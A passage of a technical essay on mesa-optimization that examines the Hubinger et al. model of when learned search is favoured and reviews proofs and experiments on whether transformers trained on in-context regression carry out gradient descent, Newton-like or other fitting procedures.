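Sometimes a division does achieve this. Suppose a developer replaces the single system that handles the 100 instances of the earlier example with 20 services that handle 5 instances each. If every service gets its own 1,000 bits of training, N is 5 and search is no longer worthwhile. Each instance gets 200 bits, twice as many as before, but the total amount of training is twenty times as large. If the services have to share the original 1,000 bits, each service gets 50. Search still isn't worthwhile, and each instance gets only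 10 bits, compared with 100 under the single system. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that services could avoid learned optimizers "while still remaining competitive", but in this example they remain competitive only with the larger training budget.

In other cases the division changes nothing. Imagine a company that predicts missing values from example pairs for fifty customers and trains a separate network for each. If every prompt involves a new weight vector, each network is trained on as much variety as a single joint network would be, so training favours a fitting procedure just as strongly. Splitting a translation system by target language could have a similar result, since each service still receives any sentence in the source language. A division helps if it separates instances that need different solutions, which dividing by customer or product often doesn't do.

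The model's result can also depend on how one counts N. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that "there are multiple different levels at which one can chunk an environment into instances". Consider a service that replies to letters of eight kinds, such as complaints and orders, which contain 10,000 different combinations of details. In the linear example, search has no advantage if each kind of letter counts as an instance (N = 8), but a large one if each combination of details does (N = 10,000). The choice between these counts changes neither the letters nor the network that training would produce.

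Their remedy is to vary one level at a time while holding the variety at every other level fixed. This gives meaning to a claim such as "adding a ninth kind of letter makes the environment more diverse". But a developer relying on task restriction would need to know whether an existing service is above or below the point where search becomes worthwhile, and this method cannot determine that.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest a safeguard that does not require a small N. Developers could program the search themselves and let the network learn only the objective, which would make a learned search less useful. A commenter on a copy of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* on another forum says this would also make the objective easier to access.

 

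### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a wholly distinct policy. Suppose instead that a share s of the tuning is useful for every instance, and training has to divide only the rest among them. The first term of the formula then becomes (P − f(x)) · (s + (1 − s)/N). With f(x) = 10x and s = 0.05, the break-even point rises from 10 instances to 19. With s = 0.2, search is never worthwhile, however many instances there are, because each bit of search displaces ten bits of tuning that would have given every instance at least two bits.

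A comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised this objection using the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next word. The commenter inferred that general pretraining becomes more useful as the number of tasks grows, which is the opposite of what the paper's model implies.

It is hard to say what "shared" means in regression. The same improvement in a network's answers counts as shared tuning if the network evaluates the least-squares formula directly, and as x if it takes gradient steps. The model therefore gives better support to the claim that varied instances favour a procedure that adapts to each instance than to the claim that this procedure must be a search.

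Definitions of search leave the same gap. johnswentworth describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Oliver Sourbut objected that this seems to include inverting a matrix to find a least-squares solution. He would call that a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for processes that weigh proposals. *Searching for Search* (2022) grants that search has clear examples but concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is" when it comes to describing the wider class.

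Hubinger and colleagues assume that the effort needed to learn to search, f(x), is roughly the same for any N, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks alike in every environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false" because practical search relies on knowledge of the subject. For example, finding the longest path through a network of roads is hard in general but easy if the roads never lead back to an earlier point, and a program that exploits this is useless elsewhere. One reply was that f does vary with the environment, but that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, though the commenter had the opposite intuition.

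The argument can hold even if the training required for each bit of search depends considerably on N, the number of instances. If each bit requires 10 + N/2 bits of training, for example, learned search is still worthwhile once N exceeds 20. For it not to be worthwhile at any N, the training required per bit would have to grow at least as fast as N, as it would if training had to teach the network a separate way of searching for each instance.

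Limited computation at run time is a more practical restriction. Hubinger and colleagues note that x must have some maximum. If the network in the linear example can do at most 30 bits of search, then at N = 100 it does 30, leaves 700 bits for tuning and gets 37 bits per instance, compared with 100 without the limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before each output. Networks that can store intermediate results and return to them are less limited, so Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour learned optimizers. A language model that writes out its working before it answers has this kind of memory.

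Another comment under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system can tell which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. Programmers gave AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, the exact rules of its games, so its built-in search could look ahead without error. Researchers trained networks to play the video games Dota and StarCraft well without that approach. The commenter took this as evidence that training can do most of the optimization in a complicated environment, unless those networks had learned to search in ways nobody could see.

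The same commenter suspected that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, given a large enough network and enough training. Someone replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. The player starts with a random string of characters. On each turn the player adds either A or B, and a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version with no known pattern linking it to the original. After ten turns the player wins if the first bit is 1. Heuristics seem useless here, but a player who can calculate the hash can try different continuations until one wins. The commenter agreed that the claim had to be restricted to "realistic" tasks and admitted to having no definition of one. The game fits the model unusually well because its instances share nothing except the procedure for solving them. Most useful services deal with material that has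 patterns, and heuristics can go much further there.

### Prediction as well as action

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* noted that the paper hardly discussed supervised learning, in which a network learns to give the right output for each input. The commenter wrote that a pure predictor trained on diverse enough data could also become a learned optimizer, and that developers might overlook this because it seems counterintuitive.

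The formula also applies to prediction, since nothing in it depends on actions or rewards. An instance can be a prompt, a policy can be a rule for predicting the missing output, and x can be the network's work on the examples in the prompt. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis made the related point that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized an answer, which puts direct pressure on them to solve problems in general ways. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning when developers do not repeat training examples. Garg's regression network, which only predicts numbers, trained without repeated examples.

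## Proofs that an attention layer can perform gradient descent on its prompt

For linear regression, one can write down the weights of a small attention layer and check by algebra that its output equals the result of a gradient step on the examples in its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues did this in 2022, and several groups have since proved that training can lead to such weights. The same algebra shows which inputs the layer fails on.

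### One gradient step in one layer

The construction uses linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to turn the match scores between query and keys into positive proportions that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which may be negative. Each position in the prompt before the last holds one example, an input xᵢ together with its output yᵢ. The last position holds the query input x_q, with a zero in place of the missing output.

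On the gradient-descent side, one step of size η on the squared error of N examples changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The prediction for x_q therefore changes by

Δw·x_q = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x_q)

If w starts at zero, the prediction after the step is (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

On the attention side, choose the layer's weights so that the key of each example is xᵢ, its value is yᵢ, and the query vector is x_q. The match score is then xᵢ·x_q. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds up the results and scales the sum by η/N, which gives

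(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

The two expressions are identical for every prompt. Nearly all the weights in this construction are zeros and ones, leaving only the scaling factor to choose.

The layer changes only a temporary copy of the prompt's data, and never stores w or changes its own weights. After a gradient step, the error on example i is (w + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ, which equals w·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ). Subtracting Δw·xᵢ from yᵢ therefore gives the same error as adding Δw to w. Von Oswald and colleagues give the values a minus sign so that the layer makes this subtraction in every position at once. Each yᵢ is then replaced by the part of it that the step has not explained. In the last position, the layer turns the zero into −Δw·x_q, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction.

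A second layer of the same kind can take another step, using the leftover outputs as its data, so a stack of K layers can take K steps.

### A worked example

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and η = 0.4, the scaling factor η/N is 0.2. For the query x = 3, the match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying them by the outputs 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30, and 0.2 × 30 = 6, the correct answer under the rule y = 2x. The leftover outputs are 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 4 = 0, so a second layer would have nothing to correct.

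The table gives the results for this prompt and two others, all with the same network. The weight after the step is 0.2 times the sum in the second column.

| Examples in the prompt | Sum of x × y | Weight after the step | Answer for x = 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, −1), (2, −2) | −5 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 40 | 8 | 24 | 6 |

The second prompt has a different rule, y = −x, and the network answers correctly. It would also be correct for any other weight, as long as the inputs were 1 and 2. The third prompt has the same rule as the first but inputs twice as large, and the network's answer is four times the correct value.

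One step from zero gives the correct weight multiplied by η × (average of x²), where η is the step size, here 0.4. For inputs of 1 and 2, the average of x² is 2.5 and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the step gives the correct weight, 2. For inputs of 2 and 4, the average is 10 and 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the step gives 8. Least squares would divide by the average of x² in each prompt and get 2 both times. The layer can't do this division because its step size is part of its weights.

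Additional layers solve only part of this problem. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η × (average of x²), so the error shrinks only if η times the average lies between 0 and 2. With η = 0.4 and the doubled inputs, the multiplier is −3, and successive layers give weights of 8, −16 and 56. Ten layers with η = 0.1 would leave about 6 percent of the error on the original inputs and none on the doubled ones, but on tripled inputs the error would grow to about nine times its starting size.

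### Whether a single step counts as optimization

A single step from zero can also be described without mentioning optimization. The layer predicts by adding up the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer. The layer doesn't compare candidates or measure how wrong an earlier answer was.

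The kernel-smoothing description fits less well when there are several layers. Each layer further reduces the errors left by the previous one, so the network improves a solution as it runs. It is therefore more reasonable to call a deep stack of these layers a learned optimizer than a single layer, but the strongest theorems about training are about a single layer.

### What training provably finds

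The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Other weights might give a lower training loss, or training might never reach these. In 2023 three groups independently studied which weights training produces, all using linear attention and inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights give a single layer the lowest possible average error. With these weights, the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which each direction of the input has its own step size. For a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, and prompts with n examples, the best step size is

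1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) · λ + (1/n) · (sum of all the variances) ]

Suppose the inputs have two directions, with variances 1 and 0.25. For very long prompts the best step sizes are 1 and 4, so the direction with less variation gets the larger step. They fall to about 0.9 and 3.1 with 20 examples, and to 0.47 and 1 with two. Smaller steps keep a few examples from having too much influence on the layer's output, much as the penalty in ridge regression does.

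*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) reached a similar result for outputs with random noise. The best predictor in this setting is ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt. One linear attention layer can't compute that inverse because it can only add up products of the data. The paper shows that training such a layer to imitate ridge regression has the same best solution as training it to imitate a single gradient step.

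They then considered the case where each training prompt gets its outputs from a different random neural network, of any depth, instead of a weight vector. The best setting of the layer is still one gradient step for linear regression, possibly with a different step size, provided that neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the signs of the outputs changes the family of functions these networks compute. The required solutions are far more complicated, but the best procedure stays the same because the layer cannot compute a better one. Variety in the required solutions can therefore favour a general procedure only if the network can compute it.

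Neither group proved that training reaches the best setting. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett did so in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. This is not obvious, because the prediction depends on the product of two sets of weights, one for matching and one for scaling. The error as a function of the weights is therefore not a simple bowl with a single lowest point, and training could in principle get stuck. Zhang and colleagues start from small random weights that keep the two sets in balance. They also assume an unlimited supply of prompts and gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these conditions training always reaches a best setting, and the trained layer predicts

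ŷ = x_q · Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where M is the number of examples in the new prompt and Γ⁻¹ is a matrix containing the step sizes that Ahn and colleagues found.

The resulting regression method is rather poor. Suppose each input has 20 numbers, all with variance 1, and each training prompt has 40 examples. The formula then gives a step size of 0.66, so the answers are on average about a third too small. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the layer's error with 40 examples is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the much larger transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. Even a new prompt with unlimited examples would leave an error of 0.12, because training fixed the step size for prompts with 40 examples. These theorems explain how a network can learn a fitting procedure, but not how the larger transformer became so accurate.

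The results are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best setting of a two-layer network, with most of its weights held at zero, takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they proved only that the training loss has critical points at which the network takes one preconditioned gradient step per layer. At a critical point the gradient of the loss is zero, or in this case arbitrarily close to zero, so training can slow down or stop there without having found the best setting. They also proved that there can be several such points. The three-layer networks they trained did end up close to the predicted settings.

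### New rules and new inputs

The formula for the trained layer shows how it handles prompts that differ from those in training. The layer still predicts well when the rule's weight vector is one that training would almost never have produced, and when the outputs contain noise. If the true rule is not linear, the layer comes close to the best linear approximation, given long enough prompts. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples, but with few examples it may point in a direction that none of them covers, in which case the layer predicts zero.

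Changing the distribution of the example inputs can make the layer's answers wrong. If all the inputs are c times as large as in training, the answers are c² times too large, which explains the factor of 4 in the third prompt of the worked example. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares is unaffected by such a change, so the layer cannot be running least squares, even where it gives similar answers.

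Varying the inputs during training does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues also studied this case, with a new variance for each coordinate in each prompt. Training again reaches the best available setting, but the layer still has only one step size per coordinate, which it must use for every prompt. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are long, the best step size is 1/3. The layer's answer is then a third of the correct value for prompts with variance 1, correct for variance 3, and twice the correct value for variance 6. On average, its answer is a third of the correct value. More varied training data cannot produce a procedure that adapts to the scale of the inputs if the network cannot carry one out. Larger transformers with ordinary attention tolerate changes of scale better, though they also fail when the change is large enough.

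According to Kwon and colleagues, under particular starting conditions and in the limit they analyse, linear attention learns only how strongly to scale the inputs along a fixed set of directions. If each input has 20 numbers, training therefore sets about 20 step sizes. These work for an unlimited number of weight vectors, but doubling the inputs makes every answer four times too large.

By the earlier measures of narrowness, such a network is broad in its required solutions and narrow in its input domain. Breadth in one does not guarantee breadth in the other. A developer who tested the network on thousands of new weight vectors, with inputs from the usual distribution, would find nothing wrong and might wrongly conclude that it had learned regression in general. A restricted input domain need not prevent a fitting procedure from arising, and here it makes the procedure easier to learn,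 because one fixed step size is adequate when all prompts have inputs on the same scale.

### Training on sequences

In all of these proofs, the prompts are lists of examples followed by a query, which almost forces the network to fit a rule. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single linear attention layer trained, like a language model, to predict each next element of a sequence. Each sequence follows a hidden rule, xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ, with a new W for every sequence. The coordinates are complex numbers, and the matrix W rotates each one by some angle without changing its size.

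Zheng and colleagues proved that training leads the layer to perform one step of gradient descent on the earlier elements of the sequence if the first element meets a certain condition, which holds whenever its coordinates are independent, average zero and rarely take extreme values. The proof also assumes that the layer's weights start in a simple diagonal form. If the first element consists entirely of ones, which violates the condition, training does not in general lead to plain gradient descent, and they suspect that it leads to a preconditioned version instead.

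Even when gradient descent does emerge, it may predict badly. If the first element comes from a Gaussian distribution, the layer's predictions are on average only a fifth of the true values, however long the sequence is. The cause is the same as for the varied inputs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Since W never changes the size of a coordinate, the first element sets the scale of the whole sequence. This scale differs from one sequence to the next, while the layer has a single step size. In both cases, if s is the average squared size of a coordinate in a long prompt, the average answer as a fraction of the truth is

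(average of s) × (average of s²) / (average of s³)

where the averages run over all prompts. For exponential variances this is 1 × 2/6 = 1/3, and for the square of a standard Gaussian number it is 1 × 3/15 = 1/5.

The fraction equals 1 if s is the same in every sequence. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which only one coordinate of the first element is nonzero and its size is always c. A step size of 1/c² then suits every sequence, and the predictions become exact as the sequences grow longer. They note that common distributions fail this stricter condition, but expect networks with more layers to overcome the problem. A model can therefore learn to perform gradient descent and still predict poorly on its training data.

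### Softmax attention and nonlinear rules

Real transformers use softmax, and one softmax layer does not reproduce the gradient step exactly. When the match scores are small, softmax turns a score z into roughly 1 + z, divided by a total. The 1 makes every example contribute to the answer, even one that has nothing in common with the query. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a second attention unit alongside the first can subtract most of the contribution from the 1.

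Softmax attention also behaves more like linear attention when prompts are long. If the inputs are Gaussian, a softmax-weighted average over a very large number of examples depends linearly on the query, as in linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this similarity to extend the convergence result of Zhang and colleagues to softmax attention with long but finite prompts. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) studies the training of softmax attention directly. Like Zhang and colleagues, it combines the key and query weights into a single matrix, a common simplification in this field. It also mentions work from 2025 in which training went markedly differently when the two sets of weights were kept separate, so the simplification may matter.

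Other constructions handle nonlinear rules. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the small network between two attention layers can convert each input x into a list of features m(x), and the next attention layer then takes a gradient step on those features. If m(x) contains x and x², for example, the layer can fit a curve. They also show that each position need not hold an input together with its output, since an earlier attention layer can copy the output into place. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends this work to reinforcement learning. It also describes a 2025 construction for two-stage least squares, a method economists use when the inputs are correlated with the noise. Constructions like these show what a transformer could do, but each needs a separate proof that training would find it.

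In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025), a network trained on nonlinear rules learns a procedure that looks quite unlike gradient descent. The inputs come from a limited set of features, and the network starts by attending equally to every example. During training, its attention shifts almost entirely to the examples that have the same feature as the query, as long as the rules do not change too steeply from one input to another. The trained network, with its weights fixed, then adapts to the new rule in each prompt by looking up the outputs of those examples, without optimizing anything.

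## What transformers trained only on regression problems learn

The proofs about training mostly concern a single layer of linear attention. Researchers have studied what larger networks learn by training them on regression prompts and comparing the results with known methods. By 2023 the most common view was that these networks run gradient descent internally. That view has held up for the simplest networks, but papers from 2025 and 2026 have made it much harder to defend for ordinary transformers.

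### Answers that match least squares

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained in 2022 came close to least squares for every number of examples they tried, even with fewer than 20, when infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Least squares gives the shortest of these vectors, so the network must do something similar. It must also do more than take one gradient step, which would be far less accurate.

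The match doesn't show how the network finds its answers. Gradient descent started from zero and run long enough also ends at the shortest weight vector that fits. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), every sensible method eventually gives 6 for x = 3. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to look inside the network or find prompts where the methods give different answers.

Akyürek and colleagues showed that a chain of transformer layers can carry out one step of gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the regression weights slightly at each step. They also found that trained transformers perform about as well as models fitted by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether training ever finds the transformer weights used in that construction. Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen quantity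 off another network's internal values, and reported preliminary evidence that the later layers encode the regression's weight vector. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and almost any method of solving the problem could put it there.

### One trained layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights and answers of a trained layer of linear attention with those of a layer constructed to perform exactly one gradient step. They trained the first layer on prompts of ten examples, with ten numbers in each input, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Every training step used newly drawn regression problems, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They tuned the constructed layer's step size on 10,000 problems.

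On another 10,000 problems, the two layers had the same average error and gave nearly the same answers. A linear attention layer's answer is a linear function of the query, so how fast the answer changes with each number in the query gives the weight vector the layer has in effect fitted. The two layers' weight vectors also matched almost perfectly.

Two layers could agree on all of this and still compute their answers differently, so von Oswald and colleagues ran three further tests:

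- They averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for differences of scale that have no effect on the output. The averaged layer had the same error as the other two. If the trained layer had worked in another way, averaging would probably have damaged it.
- They made the inputs or the hidden weight vectors larger or smaller than in training. The errors of the trained layer and of the gradient step changed together.
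- They applied the same layer several times in a row, with each update scaled down to keep it stable. The error fell just as it does in repeated gradient descent.

For this small network, the match with gradient descent is very close. The test with larger inputs is especially persuasive because both layers fail badly there, and nothing in training rewarded the trained layer for failing in the same way.

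### Deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper networks, still with linear attention only, the networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. A modified method that they call GD++ describes these networks well. Before each step, GD++ also changes the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt, so XXᵀ measures how much the inputs vary in each direction, and γ is a small number that training can set. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the sum of squared inputs is 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another. With γ = 0.5, these become 0.25 and about 0.19, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3. A single step size then suits both directions much better. A fixed list of step sizes can't achieve this if the directions of greatest variation differ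 between prompts.

The researchers tested a network that applies one layer twice and a network with five separate layers. Early in training both resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end they resembled GD++ much more closely, even on problems scaled differently from those in training. To match the five-layer network, the researchers tuned ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer. But when they averaged that network's weights with those of the construction, the error rose. They suspected that their correction for scale was too simple for a deeper network. Without a better correction, the evidence that the five-layer network works like GD++ comes only from its behaviour.

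The match with gradient descent was also worse when von Oswald and colleagues added the softmax attention and normalization of ordinary transformers. In another experiment, they placed each input and its output in separate positions, as Garg and colleagues had done. A two-layer network then matched one gradient step instead of two and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer seems to bring each input and output together by copying, which leaves only the second layer for fitting. They could train this network only when its first layer used softmax. They expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

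### A faster method as the rival explanation

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied a full-sized network of the kind Garg and colleagues had trained, with 12 layers, softmax attention and prompts of up to 40 examples. They argued that the network runs an algorithm much faster than gradient descent.

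Their main comparison is with the iterative Newton method, which builds up an approximate inverse of the matrix S = XᵀX by repeating the step

M ← 2M − MSM

and then computes the weight vector as M Xᵀy. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method is second-order because it also uses the curvature, which S describes.

The difference in speed shows up even with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Here S, the average of x², is 2.5. If M starts at 0.1, the starting estimate of w is 0.5, the same as after one gradient step with η = 0.1. With the remaining error measured as a fraction of the correct value, each further gradient step removes a quarter of it, while each Newton iteration squares it.

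| Newton iterations | Estimate of w (correct value 2) | Gradient steps that give the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.367 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.980 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.9998 | 32 |

If each layer of a network adds a fixed number of Newton iterations, the equivalent number of gradient steps grows exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues found this pattern by keeping the trained network fixed and training a new output step for each layer, to see what answer the network would give if it stopped there. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that produced errors most similar to each layer's. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer corresponded to roughly three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

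Results on a harder set of prompts support this. The inputs had a hundred times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, and the directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on such data, too many for a 12-layer network to perform at one step per layer. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method.

Fu and colleagues claim only that transformers approximate "some second-order method", rather than Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also kept pace with the layers. They proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. By that construction, 21 iterations would need 29 layers, but the trained network has 12, so it must be doing something that uses fewer layers. The proof also uses a different form of attention from the network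 in the experiments.

The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Fu and colleagues add in a footnote that later work found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and reaches second-order speed. GD++, the method von Oswald and colleagues propose, also corrects for curvature. Both groups therefore reject plain gradient descent as a description of what deep networks do, and they disagree mainly about which family the faster method belongs to.

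The design of the network also affects what it learns from the same data. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and stores what it has read in a limited memory. Its error was much higher than the transformer's, and it predicted recent examples better than early ones. In this respect it resembled online gradient descent, which makes one correction for each new example and then discards the example. Training on varied regression problems may lead both networks to learn a fitting procedure, but the problems alone don't determine which procedure they learn.

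### Networks that only predict the next element

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the lists of examples with sequences. The simplest sequences follow the kind of rule that Zheng and colleagues later analysed, with a new hidden matrix for each sequence. Pairs of neighbouring elements serve as the examples, and the network has to form these pairs itself.

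A single layer of linear attention again learned to take one gradient step, almost exactly. With six layers, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention unit with an expression that has 16 adjustable numbers, with almost no loss in performance. But the expression is too convoluted to recognize as a particular method, so they used probes. Deeper layers encoded the next element more accurately. The layers also encoded the latest element multiplied by an approximate inverse of the data matrix, as one would expect if the network corrects for curvature while it fits the rule.

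Ordinary transformers with seven softmax layers showed the same two trends. Their error fell with sequence length in almost the same way as that of a theoretical method for fitting a linear rule, run for seven steps. This comparison is stronger because the researchers chose the method's parameters to give the best predictions rather than to match the transformers.

They also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the elements contained enough numbers, the network worked almost as well as before, unless the replaced layer was the first. The first layer has to copy neighbouring elements into one position, which linear attention does poorly. The result counts against the idea that later layers look up the most similar earlier element, since such a lookup relies on a strongly nonlinear use of softmax. It does not prove that the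 later layers take gradient steps, because a linear attention layer can do many other things. A more direct test would be to change the network's intermediate estimate of the rule and check whether the next layers correct it as gradient descent would.

The networks trained on sequences could also solve regression prompts, which they had never seen. Their first layer pairs every element with the next, so it turns the prompt x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ into the pairs (x₁, y₁), (y₁, x₂) and (x₂, y₂), the second of which is meaningless. A prompt with n examples produces n − 1 of these false pairs, and the network fits them along with the real ones. Its error rises slightly and then falls as the prompt gets longer. Least squares, given the same pairs, also fits the false ones and has a similar error curve. A network that had learned regression itself would not be expected to fit the false pairs, so this is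 good evidence that training for prediction produced a fitting procedure that carried over, with its flaws, to a new task.

### Tests outside the training range

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) took the opposite view in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They used the same kind of network as Garg, with 20 numbers in each input and 40 examples, but they restricted the training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace. Any ten independent directions within that subspace are enough to describe every training input. They then tested the network on inputs from the same subspace, from the ten dimensions at right angles to it, and from the full space.

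Least squares works in all three cases. The transformer did well only in the first, and its error grew gradually as the researchers mixed in more of the unfamiliar directions. It didn't simply ignore those directions, since its errors differed from those of least squares applied to the familiar part of each input.

Hill and colleagues also found that the network's error tended to be lower when the values in its last layer were closer to their usual pattern. On familiar prompts, these values varied mainly along two fixed directions. The researchers used this pattern to define a range that should contain 95 percent of familiar prompts. About 94 percent of new prompts from the training subspace fell within it, but only 19 percent of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace did. For a network trained on the full space, both figures were above 90 percent.

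The paper concludes that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how such transformers generalize. This is convincing for the textbook versions, which treat all directions alike, but less so for gradient descent with learned step sizes. If a linear attention layer trains only on inputs from one subspace, its training error doesn't depend on the step sizes for the other directions, so training never sets them. Such a layer could take perfect gradient steps on inputs from that subspace and still fail on inputs outside it.

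Hill and colleagues got similar results when they restricted the hidden weight vectors instead of the inputs. A network trained only on weight vectors from one subspace minimizes its training loss by keeping its estimates within that subspace. Even the best possible statistical method for the training data would fail when tested on weight vectors outside it.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran two tests whose results are harder to explain away. They reasoned that if each layer performs another step of an iterative method, deeper networks should become steadily more accurate until they reach the limits of computer arithmetic. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 examples and five unknowns. At first the error fell faster with each layer than it does with each step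 of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. Then it stalled near 10⁻⁸, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

Fu and colleagues had already seen progress slow in the last layers and suggested that this happens because there is little to gain once the error is tiny. Liu and colleagues point to a deeper limitation. They proved that a single softmax attention unit cannot even square every number exactly, while gradient descent and Newton's method both need exact multiplication. In training, two-layer transformers learned to copy and add numbers with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer only got its error down to 10⁻⁶ on multiplication.

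The other test left the inputs unchanged and made the hidden weight vectors ten times as large, so that all the outputs grew tenfold. Least squares, Newton's method and gradient descent with fixed step sizes then give answers ten times as large, so the squared error should rise by a factor of no more than about 100. The error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 100 million. This factor is so large partly because the original error was tiny. Even so, unusual step sizes can't explain it, because the right step sizes depend only on the inputs, which hadn't changed. The transformer's computation therefore depends on the size of the outputs in a way that none of these methods do.

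Liu and colleagues trained networks with linear attention, or another design that multiplies exactly, to perform gradient descent very precisely. To do this, they had to make the gradient step the training target and change the training procedure to reduce random noise. Applied repeatedly, these networks reached an error of about 10⁻¹³. When networks of this kind were trained in the standard way on the final answers alone, the error stayed around 10⁻⁵. A network that can carry out gradient descent precisely may therefore not learn to do so from ordinary regression prompts.

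### Formulas and written-out steps

Two further papers show how much the outcome depends on what a network trains on. In simple linear regression, where each input is one number, least squares needs only one division, which linear attention has to approximate. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that makes this approximation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that a network used such a solution after being trained to match the least-squares estimate, with a penalty that pushed its weights towards zero. This network evaluates a formula and does not search, though it is tiny and its training target already came from the formula.

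*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that adds its current estimate of the weight vector to the prompt and reads it back before the next gradient-descent step. The number of steps therefore doesn't depend on the number of layers, and can be larger in use than in training. The paper proves that the trained network also works on inputs with a different spread, as long as the variance in every direction stays safely between 0 and 2/η, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.5, variances from 0.4 to 3.6 would be acceptable. Gradient descent itself works within the same limits.

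### How far the claim holds

It is well established that one layer of linear attention learns to perform gradient descent. Its trained weights match those that implement gradient descent, it fails where gradient descent fails, and there are proofs of why this happens. But there is less reason to call this network an optimizer than any of the others.

The term "gradient-descent-like" fits deeper networks with linear attention better, but only in a broad sense. A method with a few adjustable parameters predicts their behaviour, even on rescaled problems, and this method corrects for curvature, which plain gradient descent does not.

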